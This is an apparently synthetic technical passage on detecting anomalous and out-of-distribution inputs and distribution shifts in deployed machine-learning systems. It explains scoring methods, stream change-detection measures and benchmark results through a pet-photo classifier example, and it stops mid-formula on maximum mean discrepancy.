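# Detecting anomalous inputs to deployed AI systems from their monitoring streams

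## What is watched, and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from what is normal for some process. Banks use it on payments and factories use it on machinery, and it also applies to deployed artificial-intelligence systems. Developers train such a system on one body of data and check it against another. Once it is in service, its inputs can drift away from both because cameras change, users find new purposes, or a fault elsewhere in the software garbles a field. The system usually goes on answering, so alarms for crashed servers and slow pages do not catch the problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes how a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates.

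Operators look for anomalous inputs in the monitoring stream, the time-ordered record of measurements they take from a deployed system, such as its inputs, outputs, scores and internal activations. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different source than the data on which developers trained or validated the system. To find such inputs, operators keep a reference set, a sample of inputs they accept as normal, and compute an anomaly score for each new input, a single number that should be larger for more unusual inputs. Whether an input counts as unusual depends heavily on the reference set. For example, a photograph taken at night is unusual compared with a set of daytime pictures but ordinary if the set covers both day and night.

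Suppose an animal-adoption site runs a classifier that labels uploaded photos as dogs or cats. The classifier handles 100,000 requests a day, about 69 a minute, and logs an anomaly score for each.

### What the site can log

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Corrupt files, blur, changes in brightness | Bulky, and may hold personal data |
| Embedding (a list of numbers that represents the input's content) | A change of subject matter that simple pixel statistics miss | Hard to interpret |
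| Activations (values inside the network's layers) | Unusual processing behind an ordinary-looking answer | Requires access to the model's internals |
| Logits (the raw numbers a classifier computes for each class before they become probabilities) | Weak or evenly split evidence between dog and cat | Can show high confidence on strange inputs |
| Output | A change in the mix of predicted classes | A new mix need not mean more errors |
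| Latency (time taken to answer) | Overload, faulty servers, oversized files | Weak evidence about correctness |
| Later correction or label | Whether the answer was wrong | Late, costly or missing |

Only corrections and labels measure error directly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the lack of good labels among the main barriers to monitoring. Operators use proxies instead, which can mislead. Naveed and colleagues note that a shift in predictions does not by itself establish worse performance. If the share of "cat" answers rises from 50% to 60%, the classifier may be failing, or more people may be giving up cats.

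Logging where each request came from also helps, because failures are often concentrated in a small part of the traffic and are hard to see in the overall average. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring practice, lists this among the common difficulties. If one old phone model sends 1% of the photographs and all of its uploads fail, total accuracy drops by only about one percentage point.

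### One strange input, a burst, a lasting shift

An anomaly can be a single input, such as a photograph of a fox, after which the next upload is a dog again. It can also be a burst of roughly 700 requests, as when a faulty update to the site's phone app garbles every upload until engineers withdraw it ten minutes later. If the site then signs up shelters that photograph animals in dim kennels, the incoming photographs become permanently darker. A lasting difference like this between the data the system now receives and the reference set is called a distribution shift.

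These anomalies call for detectors that use different amounts of past traffic. A rule that scores each input separately suits the fox. For the kennels, a detector should add up evidence over many requests, as CUSUM does. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning agents, describes CUSUM as best suited to sustained shifts and weaker on isolated anomalies. Bursts fit neither approach well because they are longer than a single input but shorter than a sustained shift. The 700 garbled photographs are only 0.7% of the day's traffic, so a daily average may barely change. A burst can also consist of inputs that are each unremarkable, such as 700 copies of the same cat photograph, and a detector that scores inputs one at a time will miss it at any threshold.

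How much a single error matters depends on the rest of the system. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) note that a model with 99% accuracy makes one mistake in a hundred even when nothing is wrong (for the adoption site, 1,000 a day). They argue that in well-engineered industrial systems one wrong prediction does not lead directly to an accident, because designers have removed all single points of failure. Persistent errors are more dangerous because they leave more time for a second fault to coincide with them. Their design therefore combines checks on the present moment, a window of the recent past and, using trends, the near future, though they had results only for the first. This argument does not apply where one wrong output can do the damage alone, and there a single strange input warrants its own alarm.

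### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write *x* for an input and *y* for its correct label. The data that a system meets follow a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a dog is still "dog", but the contrast and brightness of the images have changed.

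In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, when kittens arrive in spring, cats go from half of the site's uploads to 70%, but the cats look much the same as before. The input distribution p(x) changes too, because it is the sum over labels of p(y) p(x | y), and the weights p(y) have changed.

In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. Models that predict electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity are a plausible case. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) mentions that such models fail as the climate changes and renewable sources spread. After enough households install solar panels, a hot afternoon that used to bring high demand on the grid may bring much less.

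Tamang and colleagues use "concept" or "semantic" shift mainly for the arrival of new classes, such as a fox among dogs and cats. For monitoring, it helps to distinguish new classes from pure concept shift. A fox is an OOD input, so its score may stand out. A pure concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged, and because the embedding, activations, logits and output of a fixed classifier depend only on *x*, their distributions don't change either. Detecting the shift therefore requires labels or other evidence from outside the model. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, concept shift was the least monitored property, with two sources out of 94.

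### Measures for single inputs

A detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose the scores of normal photographs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those of OOD photographs follow the same curve centered at 2, and 10 of the day's 100,000 requests are OOD.

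| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | OOD inputs caught, of 10 | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 95% | 36% | 9.5 | about 36,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 5 | about 2,300 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 1.6 | about 135 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half (*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, 2025). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The detector in the table has a high AUROC of 0.92 despite its many false flags. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, as they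 usually are on a live service.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD inputs. Here it is 36%, which is much closer to what the site's staff would experience. Published values need some care because the term has a second definition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones.

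The monitor that Kaakai and Raffi describe shows the same tension on real images. It watched a Renault model that inspects welds, and it raised an alarm when a picture's brightness or blur fell outside the range in which the model had done well in tests. An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of corruption, it caught 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. A larger share of alarms would be false on a production line where bad images are rarer than in the test set.

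### Measures for streams

The true positive rate, false positive rate, AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the order of the scores, so shuffling a day's scores would leave all four unchanged. In the kennel problem, the order of events matters, so it needs measures that take order into account.

Average run length is the expected number of observations before a detector raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. In the notation of Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, *T* is the time of the alarm and ν the time of the change. Average run length is then E∞(T), where the infinity sign stands for a change that never comes. One common form of average delay is the largest value, over all possible ν, of

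Eν(T − ν | T ≥ ν)

The condition T ≥ ν excludes alarms raised before the change. Neither the average delay nor the measure of false alarms means much alone. For example, a rule that declares a change at the first request has no delay but is useless. The usual aim, as stated in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), is therefore the shortest average delay under a limit on false alarms.

Both quantities count observations, so the time they represent depends on the traffic rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that a delay of 60 samples is two months for a daily measurement and one second for a sensor that reports 60 times a second. At the adoption site, the same delay is 52 seconds, an average run length of 100,000 means one false alarm a day, and 3 million means one a month.

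The same detector can rank very differently under the two families of measures. Suppose every flag at the table's threshold of 3 is treated as an alarm that the whole stream has changed. If the scores are independent of one another, the average run length is one divided by the false positive rate, about 740 requests, which means a false alarm every eleven minutes. That is far too often to be useful, but counting the same flags over time works well for detecting a lasting shift. Flags normally appear about once in 740 requests, and would appear about once in six if all traffic moved to the OOD curve. The detector could recognise that change within a few dozen requests, even though it misses 84% of individual OOD inputs.

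### A level nobody sees

Real shifts are often much smaller. Anomaly scores vary from one photograph to the next because one dog is half hidden by a sofa and another has an odd haircut. This chance variation is noise. The scores fluctuate around a level that is a hidden state, meaning that nobody observes it directly and one has to infer it from noisy measurements. When the stream looks different from yesterday, one has to work out whether the level has moved or chance has produced an unusual run.

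*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* illustrates the difficulty with a mean that moves from 0 to 0.1 while the standard deviation stays at 1. A single score is almost useless for detecting this shift, since scores above 2 make up 2.3% of the total before it and 2.9% after. Averaging more scores makes the shift easier to detect but takes longer. The average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 100 scores, that is 0.1, as large as the shift itself. With 10,000 scores, or two hours and 24 minutes of the site's traffic, it is 0.01, and the shift is unmistakable. Independence is an optimistic assumption for web traffic, however, because one user may upload thirty pictures of the same litter, and correlated scores provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

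The contrast between judging the latest point and using the history goes back to factory quality control. Halme and Koivunen trace judging the latest point to Walter Shewhart, whose rule raised an alarm when an observation fell outside set limits. They trace using the history to E. S. Page, who proposed moving averages and cumulative sums because Shewhart's rule can be very slow to detect small changes.

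### From score to response

For each photograph, the site computes a score against its reference set and uses it in two ways. First, the software immediately compares the score with a threshold and may hold back the answer or pass the picture to a person. Kaakai and Raffi give this job to a separate controller, which combines the model's output with the monitor's result into a "safe output". Second, the software uses the score to update a running quantity, such as a CUSUM total or a Kalman filter's estimate of the hidden level. When that quantity crosses its own threshold, an engineer receives an alarm, looks for the cause, and then repairs the app, returns to an older model, or retrains the current one.

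Naveed and colleagues divide the work into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The define stage comes before any data arrive and includes choosing the reference set and thresholds, without which the same score can support opposite conclusions. They found that detection and alerting were largely automatic, while people still did most of the setup and investigation. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly. There is also little evidence that whole monitors work. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and nine reported one in live production.

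## Scoring how unusual a single input is

The adoption site can compute an anomaly score for a photograph from the classifier's logits, from the features in its later layers, from the ranges of its activations, or from a separate model of normal photographs. Most of these scores are post-hoc, meaning they apply to an already trained classifier without changing its weights. Papers often define them so that a low value signals an OOD input. The formulas below flip the sign where necessary, so a larger score always means a more unusual input.

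### Scores from the logits

For each class *k*, the classifier computes a logit z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

The score relies on the classifier giving no class a high probability when a photograph is unlike any known class. It fails when the classifier gives a wrong class a high probability. A fox has a muzzle and pointed ears, and a classifier that uses those features to tell dogs from cats may label it "dog" with 99% probability. The score also fails on normal photographs that are hard to label, such as one of a dog and a cat in the same basket.

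Two other scores use the logits directly:

maximum logit: s(x) = −max_k z_k

energy: s(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A classifier with three classes shows how they differ from MSP.

| Logits | Top probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | about −10 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | 3 | about −3 |

The second set of logits is the first with 7 subtracted from each. In the softmax formula, this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−7), and the factor cancels. Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between the logits, so MSP gives both inputs the same score. An energy threshold of −5 would pass the first and flag the second.

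The level matters because a logit measures how strongly the features support a class. A clear photograph of a dog usually gives strong support for "dog". A strange object may give weak support for "dog" and even weaker support for "cat", so that both logits are lower than for the photograph but the gap between them is the same. This is only a tendency, because the usual training loss depends on the probabilities alone. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change the loss, so training does not directly fix the level.

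With little training data, the tendency can reverse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits and tested it on characters from Omniglot, a collection of 50 alphabets. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.056, so a random Omniglot character got a larger top logit than a random digit about 94% of the time. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is closely related to MSP, had an AUROC of 0.145. With 5,000 training digits, both scores improved, but the maximum logit was still worse, at 0.59 compared with 0.72 for entropy.

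Energy and maximum logit are usually close, because the largest term dominates the sum in the energy formula. With *K* classes they differ by at most log *K*, which is 0.69 for a classifier with two classes, such as dogs and cats. They differ most when several classes have equally high logits. Logits of (5, 5, 5) give an energy of about −6.1, against −5 for (5, −5, −5), so the ambiguous input is scored as more normal. This helps when an image shows both a dog and a cat, but not when a strange object weakly activates every class.

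### Distances between features

The layer before the logits produces a feature vector *h*, often with hundreds or thousands of numbers. One can compare it with the feature vectors of the reference set. The Mahalanobis score first computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those means. It then takes the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of that variation:

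s(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose there are only two features, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A photograph 10 units from the dog mean along the first feature scores 1, which is ordinary, but one 10 units away along the second scores 100. A version without labels uses one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole reference set.

The Mahalanobis score fails when the network never learned the features that would set the new input apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training hadn't required it to separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

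Distance-based scoring can also fail when the right features are present, because the distance includes many directions that are irrelevant to how the anomalous inputs differ from normal ones. Li and colleagues tested this on four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they kept only the feature directions that worked best for a particular OOD set, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the OOD set to find those directions, and directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

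The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It is the distance from *h* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set:

s(x) = ‖h − h_(k)‖

The nearest-neighbour score suits features that form irregular groups. If the site's dogs form separate clusters for puppies, greyhounds and dogs in knitted sweaters, a photograph near any of them counts as normal, whereas a single mean might fall in the empty space between the clusters. In the experiment with 500 digits, Raina and Schmah applied the score to the whole logit vector and reached 0.991 on the Omniglot characters, where the top logit alone had failed badly. However, the site must store the reference features and search them for every upload.

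Mistakes in the reference set also affect any distance score. If the site's "normal" photographs mistakenly include a few dozen foxes, the next fox will have close neighbours. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this fault in his own test on scanned documents, which treated memos as OOD even though the model had trained on memos and the reference set still contained them. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.634 and the Mahalanobis score 0.555. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, these rose to 0.924 and 0.937.

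### Density and reconstruction error

One can also train a second model on normal inputs alone instead of using the classifier's features. A generative model estimates the probability density p(x) of normal inputs, and the score is −log p(x). An autoencoder compresses an input and rebuilds it as x̂, and the score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Either model should do poorly on inputs unlike its training data.

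The density score can fail badly on images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for distinguishing CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, from SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. The likelihood from a diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.091, so the model usually gave house numbers a higher density than the kind of picture it was trained on.

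Part of the explanation is that when inputs have many dimensions, the one with the highest density can look very different from typical ones. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each were an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the image with the highest density would be all zeros, a flat grey square. Yet images drawn this way would almost always lie between 53 and 58 units from it, because distances concentrate around √3072, or about 55. Typicality tests therefore flag densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. In the comparison by Barkley and colleagues, one such test reached 0.870 on the house numbers.

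Reconstruction error has a similar weakness, because some strange inputs are easy to reconstruct. In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) tested an autoencoder on astronomy pictures, with everyday photographs as the normal class. It scored 0.186, probably because large areas of black sky are easy to reproduce. However, to save memory, they trained it on only a tenth of the reference images, which may have lowered its score.

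Generative scores do better in other domains. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) studied a classifier that judges whether recordings of brain activity are normal, and reports that its performance dropped almost to chance on OOD recordings. MSP separated these recordings poorly, while a generative score detected them well.

### Range checks on activations

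A range check records the values that each neuron normally takes. The method of Hinkamp and colleagues passes clean data through the network and stores an interval for every neuron *i*, from a low quantile of its activations to the matching high one:

I_i = [Q_i(σ), Q_i(1 − σ)]

The score for a new input is the number of neurons whose activations fall outside their intervals. With σ = 1%, each neuron is outside its interval for 2% of normal inputs. The image model tested had up to 17,664 monitored neurons, so an ordinary photograph would put about 350 of them outside their intervals. The threshold for flagging an input has to be well above that. The suggested threshold is a fraction of all neurons, such as 10%.

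The check adds little computation because the network computes the activations anyway. On 12 datasets of tabular data, it took around 2 milliseconds per pass over the test set, while the most accurate alternative, an autoencoder, took roughly 100 times as long. The check's average AUROC was at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the autoencoder. On the astronomy pictures, it reached 0.96 with its best settings. On a set of animal-based optical illusions, it reached 0.99, but an isolation forest, which measures how few random splits it takes to separate an input from the rest, did slightly better. Both image tests used rather obvious kinds of OOD input, and neither compared the check with energy or feature distance.

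A range check treats each neuron separately and can miss an unusual combination. If two neurons normally rise and fall together, an input that drives one high and the other low may still keep both inside their intervals. The Mahalanobis score would be high for this input because the covariance matrix includes the correlation between the two neurons.

### Scores for text

Suppose the site adds an assistant that answers written questions about pets. An encoder can turn each question into an embedding, for example by averaging the vectors that a language model computes for the question's tokens (words or pieces of words). The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour formulas then apply unchanged. The embedding of a question about income tax should be far from those of the reference questions on feeding and vaccination.

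*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) studies chatbots that answer from a fixed knowledge base. A simple geometric rule based on a ball of fixed radius reached an average accuracy of 91% over 16 subject areas, with only seven embedding directions on average. Logistic regression reached 95% with 140 directions, but it needs examples of out-of-scope questions to train on. Embedding distance is weakest at detecting inappropriate requests about an expected subject. "How much chocolate can a dog eat safely?" and "How much chocolate would kill a dog?" share most of their content, so an encoder may put them close together.

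Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a language model. For tokens t_1 to t_n it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Garbled text and unfamiliar languages tend to have high perplexity. But perplexity is a density score and has the same flaw as density scores for images. A page that repeats one word has low perplexity, though no ordinary customer would send it. The tax question is fluent English and may also have low perplexity, while a sensible question about a Xoloitzcuintli has high perplexity because of the name. Perplexity and embedding distance therefore detect different kinds of unusual input. Averaging perplexity over the whole text can also hide a short strange passage, which token-level scores can reveal.

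Uncertainty scores can also do badly on text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another on sentence pairs from two other datasets. When the uncertainty threshold was set to accept 95% of normal inputs, it also accepted more than 92% of the pairs from each dataset. One of these datasets, SNLI, has the same task and labels, so accepting its pairs may do little harm.

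### Which scores win where

For years, researchers tested new scores on different pairs of datasets, which made the results hard to compare. OpenOOD, a shared benchmark released in 2022 and updated to version 1.5 in 2023, standardized the tests. The benchmark separates near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) inputs, such as new classes that resemble the known ones, from far-OOD inputs, which are more obviously different.

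*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used this framework to compare 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. The eight OOD sets ranged from subtle new objects to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures. SCALE, which rescales activations before computing an energy, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, while MSP ranked low. GRAM, which compares correlations between activations across many layers with those seen in training, had an average rank of 6.54 but was more consistent than SCALE.

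The ranking depended heavily on the training recipe. SCALE and several similar methods were at or near the top on the standard ResNet-50, the model on which researchers usually develop such scores. Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, and SCALE and the similar methods then lose much of their advantage. The particular pairing of score and classifier accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of score or classifier alone. Krumpl and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour distance, GRAM or a relative form of the Mahalanobis score for models with heavily customized training. AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard model and then declined slightly.

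They also separated two tasks that a single AUROC mixes together, finding the classifier's mistakes on normal images and finding OOD images.

| Score | Mistakes vs correct answers, normal images only | OOD vs correctly classified normal images | OOD vs misclassified normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

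MSP is the best of the three at finding mistakes, but it separates them poorly from OOD images. GRAM is useless for finding mistakes, but it separates OOD images from normal ones equally well whether the classifier was right or wrong on the normal ones. For the adoption site, MSP would be better for sending doubtful photographs to a person, and GRAM would be better for spotting foxes.

Newer comparisons take the features from large pretrained models instead of a classifier built for the task. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared six such models without further training and reported that the image encoder DINOv2 beat the others by a large margin with nearest-neighbour distance. Barkley and colleagues tested several sizes of its successor, DINOv3. They compared the Mahalanobis score without labels to ReSCOPED, their own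 typicality score, which uses a small diffusion model trained on the features. The table below gives AUROC values, with two older generative scores for comparison. One of these, DoSE, checks whether several statistics of a generative model take their usual values.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers (obvious) | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, similar pictures of other objects (subtle) | ImageNet-200 vs two sets of similar objects (subtle), average |
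|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.521 | – |
| DoSE | 0.955 | 0.571 | – |
| Mahalanobis, small DINOv3 | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.707 |
| ReSCOPED, small DINOv3 | 0.994 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| Mahalanobis, large DINOv3 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.887 |
| ReSCOPED, large DINOv3 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.882 |

DoSE performs very well on house numbers but is close to guessing on CIFAR-100, so a good result on obvious inputs is weak evidence of a good result on subtle ones. The two scores that use DINOv3 features, Mahalanobis and ReSCOPED, are almost tied on the obvious pair at every encoder size. On the ImageNet pair, Mahalanobis is clearly better with the small encoder, ReSCOPED is better with the medium one (0.834 to 0.797), and the two are nearly equal with the large one. Much of their improvement over the older scores may come from the DINOv3 features, which the older scores did not use.

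The results of Krumpl and colleagues seem to show the opposite. In their study all the scores did poorly on subtle inputs, and leaving those inputs out raised the share of variation explained by the pairing of score and classifier from 21% to 33%. The difference probably comes from the features. DINOv3 makes obvious inputs easy for any reasonable score to detect, so only subtle ones separate good scores from bad. An ordinary ResNet-50 can still give a handwritten digit a confident label, and whether a score detects the digit as unusual depends on how the training recipe shaped the activations.

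For text, Barkley and colleagues found a similar gain from larger models. On CLINC150, a set of user requests to an assistant, some of which fall outside its known purposes, the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.791 with BERT, an older language model, to 0.903 with the newer and much larger Qwen3-4B. But when the task was to distinguish film reviews from other kinds of text, the score was 0.965 with BERT and 0.951 with Qwen3-4B.

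Strong results on photographs do not carry over to every field. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, gave a simple classifier examples of both normal and OOD features to test whether the two differed at all. On three of five tasks, the classifier's AUROC was about 0.5, so the encoder had kept no usable signal and a better scoring method would not help. On the other two, the classifier reached 0.6, about 0.08 above the average detector, so the detectors had missed some of the usable signal.

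### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues mainly object that none of the usual scores measures whether an input comes from another distribution. Logit scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to assign, and feature scores measure how far the input's features are from those seen in training. Uncertainty and distant features often coincide with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but not always.

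Experiments by Li and colleagues show that a classifier can be unsure about normal inputs and confident about anomalous ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is unsure which of several correct labels to choose, even though the pictures belong to the data it trained on. Logit scores distinguished these photographs from pictures of new objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier labeled pictures of striped textures, which were unlike its training data, so confidently that the scores did no better than chance. Across 14 classifiers and several OOD sets, logit-score thresholds that accepted 95% of normal inputs also accepted more than 60% of OOD inputs on average.

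They argue that the popular remedies leave the mismatch in place:

- Adding a logit score to a feature score helped on some combinations of model and data but not consistently.
- Training the classifier to be unsure on a collection of outliers improved the detection of most new classes. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the classifier should have handled.
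- An extra "anything else" class worked only for inputs like its training examples. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as normal data accumulate, however many strange inputs remain in the world. This fits the results of Raina and Schmah, who got large gains from Bayesian averaging but used at most 5,000 training examples.

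A density model does not escape the objection. Let p be the density of normal inputs, q the density of OOD inputs, and π the share of inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* is OOD are

π q(x) / ((1 − π) p(x))

The density p(x) is only one of the two terms in the ratio, so a worse model of normal inputs can be a better detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal inputs follow a bell curve centered at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centered at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the normal inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, flags large values and has an AUROC of 0.92.

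One reply is to use better features. A network trained only to separate dogs from cats is unlikely to represent foxes well, but a large pretrained encoder has learned from a far wider range of images. Barkley and colleagues' results show how much this helps, even without labels or retraining. Li and colleagues had anticipated the point and tested a very large DINOv2 model. They trained a linear classifier on both normal and OOD features to find the best performance any feature score could achieve. When separating ImageNet images from images of similar new objects, even this classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best ordinary score was well below it.

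Balachandran's work supports both sides. The faulty reference set shows that some dramatic failures come from how researchers build a test and disappear once the test is fixed. But in 19 corrected settings, a classifier with access to OOD examples still separated the inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no score without such access matched it. The finding needs confirmation because his paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and retracts an earlier headline result of his.

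Li and colleagues are right that MSP conflates uncertainty with strangeness, but the table from Krumpl and colleagues also shows that this objection does not apply to GRAM, which detects OOD images well even though it is no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes. GRAM is still a proxy for strangeness, but it does not measure uncertainty.

In practice, operators often want to know whether to trust an answer, and care where the input came from only because it bears on that. A blurred photograph of an ordinary dog deserves a second look if the classifier is unsure, even though it is not OOD. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* accordingly recommends using a generative score to reject recordings unlike the training data and MSP to measure uncertainty about the rest. Keeping the scores separate instead of adding them preserves the meaning of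 each, so each can lead to its own response.

The objection is a convincing warning about how to interpret these scores. A high energy or a large distance is not a probability that the input is OOD, and turning it into one requires assumptions about q and π. The scores can still be useful, since a proxy can work well for the kinds of strange input it has been tested on. The adoption site should therefore test its score on foxes, blurred uploads and screenshots rather than rely on an AUROC from house numbers.

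### Why no score detects everything

Every score loses information. If the encoder maps a fox and a dog to the same feature vector, any score computed from that vector is the same for both. Computing the score from raw pixels avoids this loss but does not produce a universal detector, because the best score depends on which OOD inputs arrive.

With the two bell curves, for example, moving the center of the OOD inputs from 2 to −2 lowers the AUROC of the detector that flags large values from 0.92 to 0.08, which is much worse than chance. The detector that flags distance from 0 in either direction has an AUROC of 0.855 in both cases. A perfect model of the normal data gives this second detector, which is a compromise for when the direction is unknown, since the first does better if the direction is guessed correctly.

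No compromise can cover all cases either. For any score, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs defines a region of accepted inputs, and a new source whose inputs all fall inside that region will never trigger a flag. The burst of 700 identical cat photographs in the previous section is such a case. Someone can also defeat a fixed score by making an input look normal, which is one reason *CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) combines three scores to detect radio jamming.

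There is also an exact limit when the two distributions overlap. Let A be the set of inputs that a detector flags. Its true positive rate is q(A), the probability that an OOD input falls in A, and its false positive rate is p(A). For every possible detector,

q(A) − p(A) ≤ TV(p, q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that p and q assign to any one set. For the curves centered at 0 and 2 it is 0.68. A threshold of 1 achieves it, with 84% of OOD inputs flagged and 16% of normal ones. For the small shift in the previous section, where the mean score moves from 0 to 0.1, the limit is 0.04. Whatever threshold the site chooses for that score, it will flag the new photographs at most four percentage points more often than the old ones.

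## Detecting that a stream has changed

Some methods for detecting a lasting shift compare a recent batch of scores with the reference set. Others, such as CUSUM, update a running total with each new score.

### Comparing a window with the reference set

A window is the most recent *n* observations in the monitoring stream. For a single score, the usual comparison is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference scores at or below *z*, and F_win(z) the same share for the window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

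D = sup_z |F_ref(z) − F_win(z)|

With a large reference set and independent scores, chance alone pushes D above about 1.36/√n in 5% of windows. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If their mean moves from 0 to 1, the true gap is 0.38, and this threshold falls below the gap once the window has 13 scores. If the mean moves only to 0.1, the gap is 0.04, and the window needs about 1,150 scores for the threshold to fall below it, or 17 minutes of the adoption site's traffic.

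The KS test handles one variable at a time. To monitor all *d* outputs of a classifier, an operator can run *d* tests and apply the Bonferroni correction, declaring a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/*d*. With ImageNet's thousand classes and α = 5%, that threshold is 0.00005. Separate tests also miss changes in how the outputs vary together.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors, such as embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. Let *x* and *x′* be independent draws from the reference distribution P, and *y* and *y′* independent draws from the current distribution Q. Then

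MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

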